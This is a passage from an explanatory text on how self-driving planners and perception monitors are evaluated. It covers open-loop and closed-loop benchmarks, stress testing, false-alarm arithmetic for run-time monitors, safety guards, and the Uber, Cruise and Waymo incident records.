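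The table compares well-known camera-based planners with two deliberately crude ones. The first continues straight at the current speed. The second, Ego-MLP, is a small network that receives the car's speed, acceleration, rate of turn and a route command, but no information about the surroundings. The figures are averages over predictions one, two and three seconds ahead.

| Planner | Distance from the human's path | Predicted collisions | Predicted crossings of the road edge |
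|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Straight ahead | 0.83 m | 1.08% | 8.62% |
| Ego-MLP, no cameras | 0.35 m | 0.37% | 2.93% |
| VAD, cameras and the car's own motion | 0.37 m | 0.33% | 2.47% |
| UniAD, cameras and the car's own motion | 0.46 m | 0.37% | 1.59% |
| VAD, cameras only | 1.25 m | 1.09% | 3.82% |

A planner with no view of the road does about as well as the best camera-based ones on the two usual measures, distance and collisions. Li and colleagues introduced the measure in the last column because the usual ones hardly penalized paths that left the road. It separates UniAD from Ego-MLP, but it is imperfect because a car can legitimately cross some of the marked edges.

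When VAD received blank camera images, it could no longer detect anything, but its planned paths stayed nearly as close to the human driver's as before. Changing the speed reading instead altered the paths drastically. The test had therefore given a good score to a planner that made little use of its cameras.

The planner's training and test recordings share a bias, as with the hypothetical carmaker's office-hours test set. Engineers could reduce the problem by reporting results for turns separately, as with any other subgroup. They would still be measuring how well the planner predicts a human driver, not what happens when the planner drives.

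### Replaying a recording or driving in a simulation

In an open-loop test, the planner proposes a path at each moment of a recorded drive, and engineers compare it with the path the human driver took. The recording continues unchanged whatever the planner proposes. In a closed-loop test, a simulated car follows the proposed path and the planner has to continue from wherever the car ends up, so only closed-loop tests expose compounding errors.

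nuPlan allows engineers to run both on the same material. Karnchanachari, Geromichalos and colleagues (2024), in *Towards learning-based planning*, describe it as 1,282 hours of driving in Las Vegas, Boston, Pittsburgh and Singapore, together with a simulator. It offers two kinds of closed-loop test. In the non-reactive kind, all other road users repeat their recorded movements. This can produce absurd collisions, for instance when the planner brakes earlier than the human did and the recorded car behind drives into it. In the reactive kind, simulated vehicles keep their distance, but pedestrians and cyclists still repeat the recording, because their behaviour is hard to model.

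In *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning*, Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues (2023) scored planners from 0 to 100 on 1,118 nuPlan scenarios. The closed-loop scores combine progress, comfort and safety margins, and usually drop to zero if the car causes a collision.

| Planner | Open loop | Closed loop, replayed traffic | Closed loop, reactive traffic |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
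| PDM-Open (learned) | 86 | 50 | 54 |
| Urban Driver (learned) | 82 | 53 | 50 |
| PlanCNN (learned) | 64 | 73 | 72 |
| IDM (hand-written) | 38 | 76 | 77 |
| PDM-Closed (hand-written) | 42 | 93 | 92 |
| Recorded human path | 100 | 94 | 80 |

The planners with the best open-loop scores drove worst. PDM-Open receives only the centerline of its route and the car's own recent motion, so it ignores other vehicles. IDM, a rule more than twenty years old for following the vehicle ahead, drove better than every learned planner in the comparison. It scored badly on the open-loop test partly because it sometimes picked a different lane from the human driver, which is harmless.

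PDM-Closed simulates 15 possible paths at each step and chooses the best using a formula that closely resembles nuPlan's own scoring, so some of its lead may come from being designed around the benchmark's scoring. The last row shows a weakness of reactive simulation. The human's recorded path loses 14 points when the traffic reacts, presumably because it cannot respond to vehicles that now move differently.

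Hallgarten, Zapata and colleagues (2024), in *Can Vehicle Motion Planning Generalize to Realistic Long-tail Scenarios?*, built a benchmark called interPlan by adding obstacles, crashed cars, jaywalkers or new destinations to nuPlan scenes. It has 80 scenarios, ten of each type. The team tested existing planners without further training. PDM-Closed fell from 92 to 42, still the best score among these planners. The learned planners all scored 25 or lower, with GameFormer falling from 75 to 11 and DTPP from 73 to 25. Nearly every planner scored zero at accident sites, where the car has to pass two stationary vehicles that have collided.

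PDM-Closed has no training data, so gaps in training data cannot explain all of this. It cannot change lanes because nobody programmed it to, which shows that written rules can omit the same situations as a dataset. The team did not retrain the learned planners on data that included accident sites, so the experiment does not separate the effect of missing examples from that of unsuitable methods.

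Hallgarten and colleagues first looked for hard cases in nuPlan itself, among scenarios where PDM-Closed scored below 60. Of the 51 they found, 20 resulted from simulation faults, such as a car starting off the road or an object suddenly appearing in front of it. In another 8, simulated vehicles behaved dangerously, for instance by running a red light. Adding all 51 to a training set would mostly teach the planner to handle artifacts of the simulator.

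Even a closed-loop test can miss faults that arise between components. nuPlan gives planners an almost perfect description of the scene, computed afterwards using later sensor data. In the invented dusk crossing, the detector reports the wheelchair user only when the car is already close. A planner's training data will rarely include a person who first appears 15 metres ahead if it consists of perfect descriptions, so a gap in the detector's training data can create a gap in the planner's. nuPlan also excludes night and heavy rain, which would have reduced the quality of those descriptions.

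### Searching for rare failures

Engineers can write 80 difficult scenarios by hand, but they will only write the ones they think of. As with perception, a search algorithm can look for failures in a simulator. For planners, it has to search over sequences of events, because a failure may occur only when a pedestrian hesitates, steps forward and then turns back.

Adaptive stress testing is designed for this. Lee (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, sets out to find the most likely path to a failure. At each step, the algorithm chooses what the unpredictable parts of the simulation do, such as how a pedestrian moves or how noisy a sensor reading is. The score rewards it for reaching a failure and otherwise adds up how probable its choices were:

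log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log p_T

Maximizing this sum means finding the failure whose whole sequence of events is most probable. If one collision needs three events with a probability of 0.1 each and another needs two with a probability of 0.01 each, the first ranks higher because it is ten times as likely. The algorithm learns by reinforcement, repeating and varying choices that scored well, and doesn't need access to the planner's internal workings.

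Lee applied the method to a prototype system that prevents collisions between aircraft. He also describes a version that looks for failures that occur in one system but not in another. After retraining a planner, a carmaker could use this version to find situations that only the new planner gets wrong. *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) extended the approach to cars and found that deep reinforcement learning turned up more likely failures than an older search method.

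Corso, Du and colleagues (2019) report in *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation* that the search tends to find collisions that no driver could have avoided, and that it keeps finding the same kind. They made the results more varied by building knowledge about driving into the score, but the resulting list of failures still doesn't show how often failures occur.

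Engineers can use importance sampling to estimate a planner's crash rate. They simulate dangerous events much more often than they occur, then give each result a smaller weight to compensate. Suppose, with invented numbers, that another vehicle cuts in sharply on 1 drive in 10,000, and that the planner crashes in 20 percent of those drives and never otherwise. The true rate is 2 crashes in 100,000 drives. In 10,000 ordinary simulated drives, there is an 82 percent chance of seeing no crash.

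Now let the vehicle cut in on half of the simulated drives. The engineers will see about 1,000 crashes, each with a weight equal to the real frequency divided by the simulated one:

weight = 0.0001 / 0.5 = 0.0002

estimated rate = 1,000 × 0.0002 / 10,000 = 0.00002

The result is correct to within about 3 percent. Ordinary simulation would need about 56 million drives for the same precision. *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* (2018) applies this idea to complete driving systems.

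The weights are the same q/t ratios that correct a test set with the wrong mix, and they have the same limits. If sharp cut-ins actually happen on 3 drives in 10,000, the true rate is three times the estimate. If the planner also crashes when a wheel comes off the lorry in front, but the simulator does not include loose wheels, the estimate will be too low, and its small margin of error will not account for the missing crashes.

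### Simulated traffic with the same gaps

The other road users in a simulator are also models, and their omissions can hide those of the planner. nuPlan's reactive vehicles use the IDM rule, which sets their acceleration to

a · [1 − (v/v₀)^δ − (s\*/s)²]

Here a is the highest acceleration, v the current speed, v₀ the desired speed, s the gap to the vehicle ahead and s\* the gap the vehicle should keep. The exponent δ controls how gently the vehicle approaches its desired speed. The rule has no term for vehicles in the next lane. Hallgarten and colleagues traced four collisions to this omission. In these collisions, simulated vehicles did not react to a car beside them although the two lanes were about to merge. The rule also has no term for impatience or distraction, so the simulation never tests a planner against a driver who refuses to let it in. interPlan therefore adds assertive drivers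 who react only once the other car is fully in their lane.

PDM-Closed generates its own paths with the same rule that controls the vehicles around it, which may make the traffic unusually easy for it to handle.

*nuPlan-R* (2025) replaces rule-based vehicles with ones whose behaviour comes from a learned model, on the grounds that the rule-based vehicles lack variety and oversimplify traffic. The new traffic shows the advantages of learned planners in complex situations more clearly. However, a traffic model that learns from recordings can have the same gaps as the recordings. If no recorded driver ever reversed out of a blocked street, the simulated traffic will probably not do so either, and a planner that cannot handle this will pass. Training the traffic model on recordings from other cities or another company would make it less likely to share the planner's gaps.

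Developers can also train simulated traffic to be difficult for the planner. *World Models as Adversaries* (2026) fine-tunes planners against learned simulators that generate such traffic, then tests the planners on a new set of 80 scenarios that combine ten base scenes with eight kinds of interaction. The set contains only rare situations from which a planner can still recover, so it excludes the unavoidable collisions that stress testing tends to find.

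### Planners that work directly from camera images

Much recent research has moved to end-to-end planners, which turn camera images directly into a path. Some are vision-language-action models, which developers build by taking a network already trained on large amounts of text and pictures and training it to drive. In *WOD-E2E*, Xu, Lin and colleagues (2025) see promise in the general knowledge of such networks. A network trained on text about road accidents might respond sensibly to an accident that is missing from its driving data. Hallgarten and colleagues (2024) found some support for this. The best result on interPlan came from combining a language model, which chose the manoeuvre, with a hand-written planner, which carried it out.

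However, general knowledge does not include the consequences of a planner's own steering mistakes. The remedy in *ChauffeurNet* is also harder to apply here, because moving the car half a metre sideways changes every pixel of the image. Engineers now generate the missing views. *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (2025) criticizes earlier open-loop tests because they start only from situations that the expert reached, and so ignore compounding errors and causal confusion. In its benchmark, NAVSIM v2, the planner makes a first plan and is then tested on artificial images of the places where that plan might have led.

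By 2026 researchers were using tests that differ considerably in how much of the loop they close, as *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) sets out in a survey:

| Benchmark | What happens after the planner's first decision |
|---|---|
| NAVSIM v1 | The simulator follows the plan for a few seconds, and the planner gets no new input |
| NAVSIM v2 | The planner gets a second, artificial view that depends on its first plan |
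| Bench2Drive | The planner drives whole routes in CARLA among reacting traffic |
| AlpaSim | The planner drives through photorealistic images that a neural network generates |

Tests that don't use closed-loop simulation still have some value. *NAVSIM* (2024) found that its score, which covers collisions, staying on the road and progress, agreed better with closed-loop results than the older method of comparing the planned path with a human driver's. The agreement improved further when the closed-loop simulation lasted 4 seconds instead of 15, as expected if errors accumulate over time.

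*Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compares published results on NAVSIM and Bench2Drive. Distance from the human path had no significant relationship with the closed-loop driving score. The NAVSIM score ranked eight planners in nearly the same order as the closed-loop test (a rank correlation of 0.90, where 1 is identical order). But its collision component had a correlation of only 0.45, compared with 0.83 for progress along the route. SafeDrive, which had the best collision score, dropped from third to fifth in the closed-loop test, which Wang and colleagues attribute to penalties for driving too slowly.

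The closed-loop score rewards finishing the route, so progress would be expected to predict it. All eight planners had collision scores between 97.8 and 99.5, so those scores barely distinguish them, and eight planners are too few to support firm conclusions. A carmaker that wants to know how often a planner hits people needs that rate reported separately. Among the 15 methods Wang and colleagues list, the best completed 71 percent of Bench2Drive's short routes without an infraction. These are research systems, and their results may be a poor guide to how commercial robotaxis perform.

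Datasets of rare events address a different gap, the shortage of unusual situations in driving recordings. Xu and colleagues, at Waymo, released 4,021 20-second segments of real driving, filmed by eight cameras. In a trial on 6.4 million miles of recordings, written rules and a language model that handles images picked out 6,888 miles, about 0.1 percent. Human reviewers kept roughly 30 percent of these, or 0.03 percent of the total. The released segments include construction zones, animals, furniture on the road and a falling scooter.

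The rules rely on labels that Waymo's software produced, such as the type and position of every object. If the software did not recognize a situation as unusual, the reviewers may therefore never have seen it. A category of manually selected scenes helps, but it includes only scenes that someone noticed. Engineers also cannot use the collection to estimate how common each type of event is on the road, because Waymo chose the segments for their difficulty.

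Xu and colleagues explain that ordinary scoring fails on such material because an emergency may have several good responses, which makes distance from one human path a poor measure of a plan. Driving partly off the road may be right if it avoids a collision, although other benchmarks penalize it. Waymo had experts rate three possible paths for each critical moment from 0 to 10, and scores a planner by how close its path comes to the highly rated ones. This is fairer to a planner that swerves left where the human swerved right, but it is still an open-loop test. The planner proposes five seconds of driving around the scooter, and the test does not check how it would continue from where that path would have taken it.

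## Detecting unfamiliar situations during operation

No test set contains every situation a car will encounter in service, so some gaps in the training data remain when the car is sold. Run-time monitors are a way to tolerate these gaps. They check the detector or planner while the car is driving and start a fallback, such as slowing down, when something appears wrong. The invented carmaker's monitor would only need to detect that the camera image is unlike the detector's training images, without having to recognize wheelchair users at dusk.

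### From an image to an alarm

A common design works in four steps:

1. After training, engineers run familiar images through the detector and record some of the numbers that its hidden layers compute. They work out each number's average and standard deviation.
2. In operation, the monitor reads the same numbers for every new image and calculates how far they lie from the averages.
3. It compares this distance with a threshold that the engineers set beforehand.
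4. If the distance exceeds the threshold, perhaps for several images in a row, the monitor starts the fallback.

For two numbers, a and b, that vary independently, the distance is

d = √( [(a − average a) / deviation a]² + [(b − average b) / deviation b]² )

Suppose that a falls as the light fades, that b falls with the height of the figure, and that a wheelchair user at dusk lies two standard deviations below average on both. The distance from the average is √(2² + 2²), or about 2.83. If a and b follow a bell curve, a threshold of 3.03 raises an alarm for 1 percent of familiar images, but not for this person. To raise an alarm for this person, the engineers would have to lower the threshold to about 2.8, which would double the false alarms.

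*Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2024) describes another monitor design that uses only the image. Engineers train a second network, an autoencoder, to compress each training image and rebuild it. If the autoencoder rebuilds a new image badly, the monitor flags that image as unfamiliar. A separate team can develop such a monitor without changing the detector. However, two networks trained on the same images may learn different features, so the autoencoder may rebuild an image well even when the detector fails on it.

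According to the survey, most studies address how to detect an unfamiliar situation but not how the system should respond. The obvious fallback is a simpler controller that does not use the faulty component, but a car can hardly drive itself if that component is perception. Developers therefore tend to have the car hand control to a human driver, which is hazardous when there is little time to react, or brake hard, which may be unsafe on a motorway.

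### Checks on inputs and on outputs

An input check tests for unusual images, while an output check tests for implausible answers, such as an object that appears and disappears from one video frame to the next. The table compares what different checks could do in a case where the detector never reports a wheelchair user at dusk.

| What the monitor checks | Warning sign | Effect in this case |
|---|---|---|
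| Camera image | It looks unlike the training images | Alarm only if the whole scene is unusual enough |
| Hidden layers | The detector's internal numbers are unusual | Alarm only if the gap shows up in those numbers |
| List of objects | Low confidence, flickering or impossible movement | No alarm, because the list contains no such object |
| Another sensor | It registers something that the list lacks | Alarm if that sensor picks up the person |

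The limitation in the third row is serious. *TRIM* (2026), which presents a monitor for detectors that use laser scans, points out that a missed object may leave no candidate detection, and so no confidence score to check. Output checks suit planners better, because a planner always proposes some movement. *On Misbehaviour and Fault Tolerance in Machine Learning Systems* (Myllyaho, Raatikainen and colleagues, 2021) cites an electric vehicle whose software capped the speed and steering angle whatever the learned controller commanded.

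Unfamiliarity is also an imperfect sign of error, because a detector may handle a strange scene correctly and fail on an ordinary one. Ferreira and colleagues therefore want engineers to judge monitors by whether they catch the model's mistakes. Under the miss rates assumed earlier, wheelchair users at dusk make up 5 percent of the people the detector misses. A monitor that flagged all of them and nobody else would miss the other 95 percent.

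### Why most alarms are false

Suppose that 1 input in 10,000 is unfamiliar, and that a monitor flags 90 percent of these but also 1 percent of familiar inputs. A million inputs then produce the following alarms:

| | Inputs | Alarms |
|---|---:|---:|
| Unfamiliar | 100 | 90 |
| Familiar | 999,900 | 9,999 |

Only 90 of the 10,089 alarms are genuine, or 0.9 percent. In general,

genuine share = πc / [πc + (1 − π)f]

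where π is the share of unfamiliar inputs, c the share of these that the monitor catches, and f its false-alarm rate. Catching every unfamiliar input would raise the genuine share only to 1.0 percent. For half of the alarms to be genuine, the monitor could flag no more than about 1 familiar input in 11,000.

Engineers could require two alarms in a row. If false alarms were independent, this would reduce their rate from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10,000, and about 45 percent of the remaining alarms would be genuine. But successive video frames are not independent, so a reflection that causes one false alarm will probably cause another in the next frame.

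Whether a detector is useful when only 0.9 percent of its alarms are genuine depends on how the system responds to them. With 111 false alarms for every genuine one, the response is worthwhile only if it prevents at least 111 times as much harm after a genuine alarm as it causes after a false one. Easing off the accelerator might meet that condition, but full braking in dense traffic probably would not.

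The same alarms could help repair the dataset. Ferreira and colleagues note that companies commonly store large numbers of images during operation, then label them and retrain. Reviewers who looked only at flagged images would find unfamiliar ones 89 times as often as in a random sample. A false alarm would take them a few seconds to review and would endanger nobody.

Standard benchmarks can hide the problem. A popular score, the AUC, is the probability that a monitor ranks a random familiar input as more familiar than a random unfamiliar one, so it does not depend on how rare unfamiliar inputs are. On a test set with equal numbers of both, 99 percent of the alarms from the same example monitor would be genuine. When one kind of input is much rarer than the other, the survey recommends a measure based on the share of alarms that are genuine.

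### What trials have measured

A useful warning system can still raise many false alarms. *Evidence of Absence* (2026) tested a system that listens for approaching vehicles hidden from view. It detected 88 percent of them, on average 1.69 seconds before they came into sight, but raised 107 false alarms per hour of recording without a hazard. An earlier method detected every vehicle but raised 350 false alarms per hour. These rates are rough because the recordings contained only about six minutes without a hazard, and the 95 percent interval for the newer system runs from 19 to 214 false alarms per hour. The system detects a known danger rather than an unfamiliar scene, but engineers have to make the same trade-off between missed detections and false alarms in both cases.

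A threshold that works at release may stop working as conditions change. *Streaming Failure Forecasting* (2026) tested monitors that warn when a learned robot controller is about to fail at a task. In simulation, a monitor with a fixed threshold raised false alarms in 8.2 to 23.2 percent of successful runs, depending on the set of tasks. A monitor that adjusted its threshold after each successful run had a false alarm rate of 8.2 to 8.9 percent. Its rate rose to between 19 and 37 percent in tests with several changes at once, where failures were frequent.

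When the researchers updated the threshold only after successful runs, the monitor flagged 94.1 percent of failing runs. When they also updated it after failed runs, false alarms fell to 0.5 percent, but the monitor flagged only 29.4 percent of failing runs, presumably because the scores from failed runs had made failure look normal. A car that adapts its monitor in service could have the same problem, especially since nobody tells the car which pedestrians it has missed. The researchers also tested physical robots, but reported no false-alarm rate for them because they had only five runs for setting the threshold, too few to aim for a 10 percent rate.

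Ferreira and colleagues found conflicting results for perception monitors and no firm basis for ranking the methods. They cite their earlier benchmark, in which most detectors of unfamiliar images produced many false alarms and missed many of the model's actual mistakes. In a more encouraging trial by another team, four monitors working together on a simulated aircraft prevented its neural network from ever steering it off the runway. But a monitor that stopped the aircraft at every opportunity would achieve the same result. Engineers therefore need to measure the harm a monitor prevents, the harm that remains, and how much the monitor disrupts service.

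A complete system must also switch safely to its fallback. *Connected Dependability Cage* (2026) combines a monitor that compares different perception models with one that flags unfamiliar objects and behaviour. Both monitors worked in a first trial, but the trial was qualitative and tested them separately, and the researchers had not yet validated the automatic switch to the fallback.

### When a monitor can learn the difference

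Monitors face a basic difficulty because engineers have no examples of the situations they failed to imagine. Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, ask when a method can succeed using familiar examples alone. "Out-of-distribution" is the specialists' term for inputs from a different source than the training data. For any rule h that classifies inputs, the paper combines two average losses:

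R(h) = (1 − α) · R_in(h) + α · R_out(h)

R_in measures mistakes on familiar inputs, R_out measures mistakes on unfamiliar ones, and α is the weight of R_out in R. The task is *learnable* if some method gets ever closer to the lowest achievable R as the number of familiar examples grows. The same method must do this for every combination of sources under consideration and every value of α.

Detecting unfamiliar inputs is not learnable without restrictions on the sources of familiar and unfamiliar inputs. If both sources can produce the same image, any rule will be wrong about it in one of the two cases, and a system cannot learn from familiar examples which mistake would matter more. Fang and colleagues show that even without such overlap, the task is learnable for standard fully connected networks only if the number of possible inputs is finite. A digital camera can produce only finitely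 many images, but far too many for this to help in practice.

Fang and colleagues also prove more hopeful results under narrower conditions. For example, a monitor can learn to detect images that clearly differ from the training data in both content and style. They conclude that engineers should not expect one method to work everywhere.

Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, relax the definition by letting the number of examples needed vary from one familiar source to another without a common limit. Absence of overlap is still insufficient, but a fixed gap is enough. If every unfamiliar input lies more than a known distance τ from every familiar one, their procedure amounts to a simple rule:

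accept an input only if it lies within τ of a training example

This rule never accepts an unfamiliar input. It may reject many familiar ones at first, but it rejects fewer as the examples cover more of the space. If the familiar inputs also lie within a region of limited size, engineers can state in advance how many examples are enough.

A lens covered in mud may well produce images that lie far from all the training data. But suppose the training data includes a particular street, people walking at dusk, and wheelchair users by day, but no wheelchair users at dusk. An image of a wheelchair user on that street at dusk would not be obviously far from the training data. The theory's guarantees do not cover this kind of case, although some monitors may still detect it.

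### Two networks with the same gap

A carmaker might hope that the detector and its monitor will rarely fail together. If each fails on 1 input in 10,000, multiplying the rates gives one joint failure in 100 million. Bloomfield and Rushby use the same figures to illustrate an argument they consider simplistic. The correct formula is

P(both fail) = P(detector fails) × P(monitor fails, given that the detector has failed)

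If a detector and its monitor each fail on 1 input in 10,000, and their failures are independent, both fail on the same input once in 100 million inputs. If the monitor instead misses half of the inputs on which the detector fails, both fail on 1 input in 20,000, which is 5,000 times as often.

A monitor that looks for disagreement between two detectors will not raise an alarm if both miss a person, because their lists of objects agree. This can happen at dusk if both networks were trained on the same office-hours recordings, which lack images taken at that time. Poor contrast can also cause both to miss the person, even if their training images differ.

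Myllyaho and colleagues warn that a backup model may share the defects of the main one. Developers can try to make the models differ by training them on different subsets of the data, but if the full dataset has no examples of wheelchair users at dusk, no subset will have any either. Separate recording campaigns, different sensors and independent labelling teams address the cause of shared defects more directly.

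Bloomfield and Rushby accept that combinations of diverse components are generally more reliable than single ones. They object to assuming a particular benefit, because engineers can gain modest confidence that the components are fully independent but have no feasible way to confirm it. As an example of a situation that could make every component fail at once, they cite a San Francisco accident in which a pedestrian was thrown under the wheels of a Cruise robotaxi.

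### Guards that keep a safe distance

Engineers can also write a conventional program that overrides the planner when a movement would be unsafe. Ferreira and colleagues give the example of an industrial robot that compares its braking distance with the distance to any obstacle a laser senses. For a car and a stationary obstacle, the basic calculation is

stopping distance = v · t + v² / (2b)

where v is the speed, t the delay before the brakes act and b the deceleration. At 50 km/h, with a delay of half a second and a deceleration of 6 metres per second squared, the car needs 23 metres. A reviewer can check this rule line by line, and nobody has to train it.

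Bloomfield and Rushby mention more elaborate schemes of this kind, such as Responsibility-Sensitive Safety and the Safety Force Field, which are meant to keep a car from creating dangerous situations. They criticise these schemes because the guard uses the same description of the surroundings as the planner, so neither can react to a wheelchair user whom the detector has missed. If the detector first reports the person 15 metres ahead, the guard brakes immediately, but the car is still travelling at about 35 km/h when it reaches the person.

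A guard with its own radar avoids this dependence. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Models are Central to AI Assurance*, consider strong assurance feasible for automatic emergency braking within narrow limits, such as forward collisions on highways below 80 mph. But such a guard doesn't address many other hazards, and it may brake unnecessarily, which can itself cause a rear-end collision. In one of their examples, the planner correctly identifies a cardboard box and prepares to drive over it, but the emergency system detects only an obstruction and brakes hard.

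A rule that stops the car for any obstacle may therefore make it too disruptive to use. Ferreira and colleagues make the same objection, arguing that an emergency braking system should stop for a pedestrian but perhaps only slow down for a moving vehicle, and that a simple laser signal is not enough to distinguish the two.

### Two perspectives on learned components

Bloomfield and Rushby distinguish two perspectives on how to make systems with learned components safe. In the *trustworthiness* perspective, engineers seek assurance of the learned components themselves through careful training, analysis, testing and restrictions on their behaviour. In the *dependability* perspective, they trust those components as little as possible and guard them with simpler ones that they can fully understand. In *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) relate this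 to a choice between "safe AI" and "safe use of AI", and clearly favour the latter.

A guard is a strong option where a simple one is enough. Engineers then do not have to find every gap in the training data, because the guard responds to the danger whatever caused the component to fail. They also do not have to prove that a network nobody fully understands has a very low failure rate.

Supporters of the trustworthiness perspective can reply that simple guards act late and cover few hazards, while better perception could detect danger earlier and allow a gentler response. Better data can also greatly reduce failures, as it did for Boeing's experimental taxiing network, which left the runway far less often after retraining. Bloomfield and Rushby welcome such improvements but do not count them as assurance, which requires a justified claim that failures will stay below a stated rate.

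They nevertheless see merit in both perspectives and describe a spectrum between them. A drone that has to stay inside a fixed block of airspace can have a purely conventional guard, since ordinary navigation equipment supplies the drone's position. A car's guard needs the positions of other people, and anything beyond crude obstacle detection will probably require machine learning. Engineers then have to seek evidence that the guard's own perception is trustworthy, including evidence about its training data.

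Bloomfield and Rushby propose layered protection like that used in nuclear power stations. A control system runs the plant, a limitation system steps in if the plant approaches unsafe conditions, and a highly assured shutdown system acts as the last resort. In a car, a second learned system with its own perception could serve as the limitation system, changing lanes early to avoid a doubtful object. It would only have to make emergency braking rare enough to be tolerable, not guarantee safety. Its task could be simpler than the main detector's, since it could put a safety margin around every object without deciding whether the object is a pedestrian or a bicycle. That seems likely to make it more reliable, but Bloomfield and Rushby consider even this hard to establish credibly.

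## What accidents, recalls and fleet records show

American agencies publish accident reports and recall filings for self-driving cars. These records contain some of the best public evidence of how such cars fail in traffic, and they usually describe in some detail what a car did. It is much harder to tell from them whether a gap or bias in the training data was responsible, because a hand-written rule, a sensor or a remote employee can cause the same behaviour.

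### The death in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an automated test car from Uber's Advanced Technologies Group killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona, as she pushed a bicycle across a lit road outside a crosswalk. The National Transportation Safety Board, an independent federal agency that investigates transport accidents, published its findings in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The board determined that the probable cause was the human operator's failure to watch the road and the driving system because her phone distracted her throughout the trip. It listed as contributing factors Uber's inadequate risk assessment, ineffective oversight of operators and lack of measures against their complacency; the pedestrian's crossing there while impaired by drugs; and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

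Training data does not appear in that finding. But the board also concluded that Uber had not adequately managed the limits of its software, including its inability to classify the pedestrian and predict her path. The sensors first detected her 5.6 seconds before the collision, when the car was about 107 metres away. NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, a technical annex, lists what the software made of her after that:

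| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted movement |
|---:|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the neighbouring lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and unknown object in turn | Stationary and along the neighbouring lane in turn |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the neighbouring lane |
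| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's path |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's path |

The predictions were wrong largely because of how Uber had designed the software. Whenever the classification changed, the software discarded the object's earlier positions, so it had no record that the pedestrian had been moving steadily across the road. It treated unknown objects as stationary. It predicted that vehicles and bicycles in a lane would travel along that lane. It assigned no goal to pedestrians away from a crosswalk, although it could predict their path from their observed movement if it kept classifying them as pedestrians. The board wrote that "the system design did not include consideration for jaywalking pedestrians".

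The software detected an imminent collision 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had programmed it to delay hard braking by one second, to avoid violent manoeuvres after false alarms. After that second, the car could no longer avoid the collision within its braking limits, so it sounded an alert and began to slow gently. Uber had also disabled Volvo's own emergency braking whenever Uber's system was driving, partly because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies. The car was travelling at 39 mph just before it hit her.

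A rough calculation suggests that the design rules alone were enough to cause the collision. The software could brake at up to 7 metres per second squared and raise its deceleration by up to 5 metres per second squared each second. From 45 mph, or 20 metres per second, the car would therefore have needed

26 m while the deceleration builds up + 16 m at full deceleration = 42 m

to stop. When the software first classified the woman as a bicycle, 2.6 seconds before impact, the car was still about 50 metres away. "Bicycle" was the wrong answer, but it would have been good enough if the software had kept her earlier positions, extended her movement across the road and braked at once.

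This suggests that the software predicted the wrong path because of an assumption written into its design. It does not explain why the classification kept changing. The training data may have included few people pushing bicycles at night, or the software may have combined its laser, radar and camera results badly. Uber's cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, and operators told investigators that they occasionally met people crossing away from crosswalks, so Uber's recordings probably contained such crossings. The board's second-by-second account of the software does not include the examples the classifier learned from, so it does not show whether anyone had selected and labelled those crossings for training.

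After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions and stop holding back the brakes. It then ran the sensor data from the crash through a September 2018 version of the software. By Uber's account, this version would have classified the woman correctly at 88 metres and begun braking more than 4 seconds before the actual impact. The correct classification suggests Uber had also improved the classifier, but the new version contained many changes, so it is impossible to tell from the replay how much of the improvement came from better training data and how much from better code.

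### A bending bus and a towed pickup

Companies that recall vehicles in the United States must file a report with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). The form has a field for the cause of the defect. In the filings for the next two cases, that field contains only "NR", for "not reported".

On 23 March 2023, a driverless Cruise car ran into the back of a San Francisco city bus at about 10 mph, injuring nobody. The bus was articulated, with two sections joined by a flexible coupling. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-029* (2023), the car at first registered both sections as the bus pulled out from a stop. The rear section then hid the front one, and the bus slowed. The software kept predicting that the hidden front was moving forward and that the rear would follow it, so the car braked too late. Cruise traced the problem to a software release of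 12 January 2023 and recalled the software on 300 vehicles.

The training data probably included articulated buses. Cruise's own account, *Why We Do AV Software Recalls*, reports that its cars met such buses every day and that the car involved had recognized that the bus could bend. The mistake depended on that recognition. A cruder system that tracked only the visible rear of the bus might well have braked in time.

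Cruise found that the collision required both sections of the bus to be visible at first, the front section then to disappear from view, and the bus to brake within a few seconds. The training data could still have lacked this sequence even if it included plenty of articulated buses, just as the invented carmaker's data includes wheelchair users and dusk but not both together. But a programming mistake in how the software tracked hidden objects would have the same effect. Cruise installed a correction on all its vehicles within two days, which makes a mistake in the code slightly more likely, because that is very little time to collect and label new recordings. However, engineers could also have retrained a model on stored or simulated examples in that time.

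Waymo's case is a more plausible example of a gap in training data. On 11 December 2023, a tow truck in Phoenix was pulling a pickup backwards and at an angle, so that the pickup stuck out into the next lane. A Waymo car approaching from behind touched the pickup. The tow truck carried on, and several minutes later a second Waymo car touched the same pickup. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024) attributes both contacts to a wrong prediction of the towed vehicle's movement. The recall covered 444 vehicles. Waymo (2024) says it developed, tested and validated a correction, then began sending it to the fleet on 20 December.

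Both cars ran the same software, and both failed to handle the same unusual arrangement within minutes of each other. The affected software had been in service since March 2022. The company called the arrangement "exceptionally rare", and a situation that rare could easily be missing from a training set.

However, rarity would also explain why nobody had noticed a bad rule. A rule that vehicles move in the direction they point, or follow directly behind whatever is towing them, would produce the wrong prediction for this pickup regardless of the training data. The filing describes the wrong prediction but not how the software arrived at it, so it does not favour either explanation.

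### Stopped school buses

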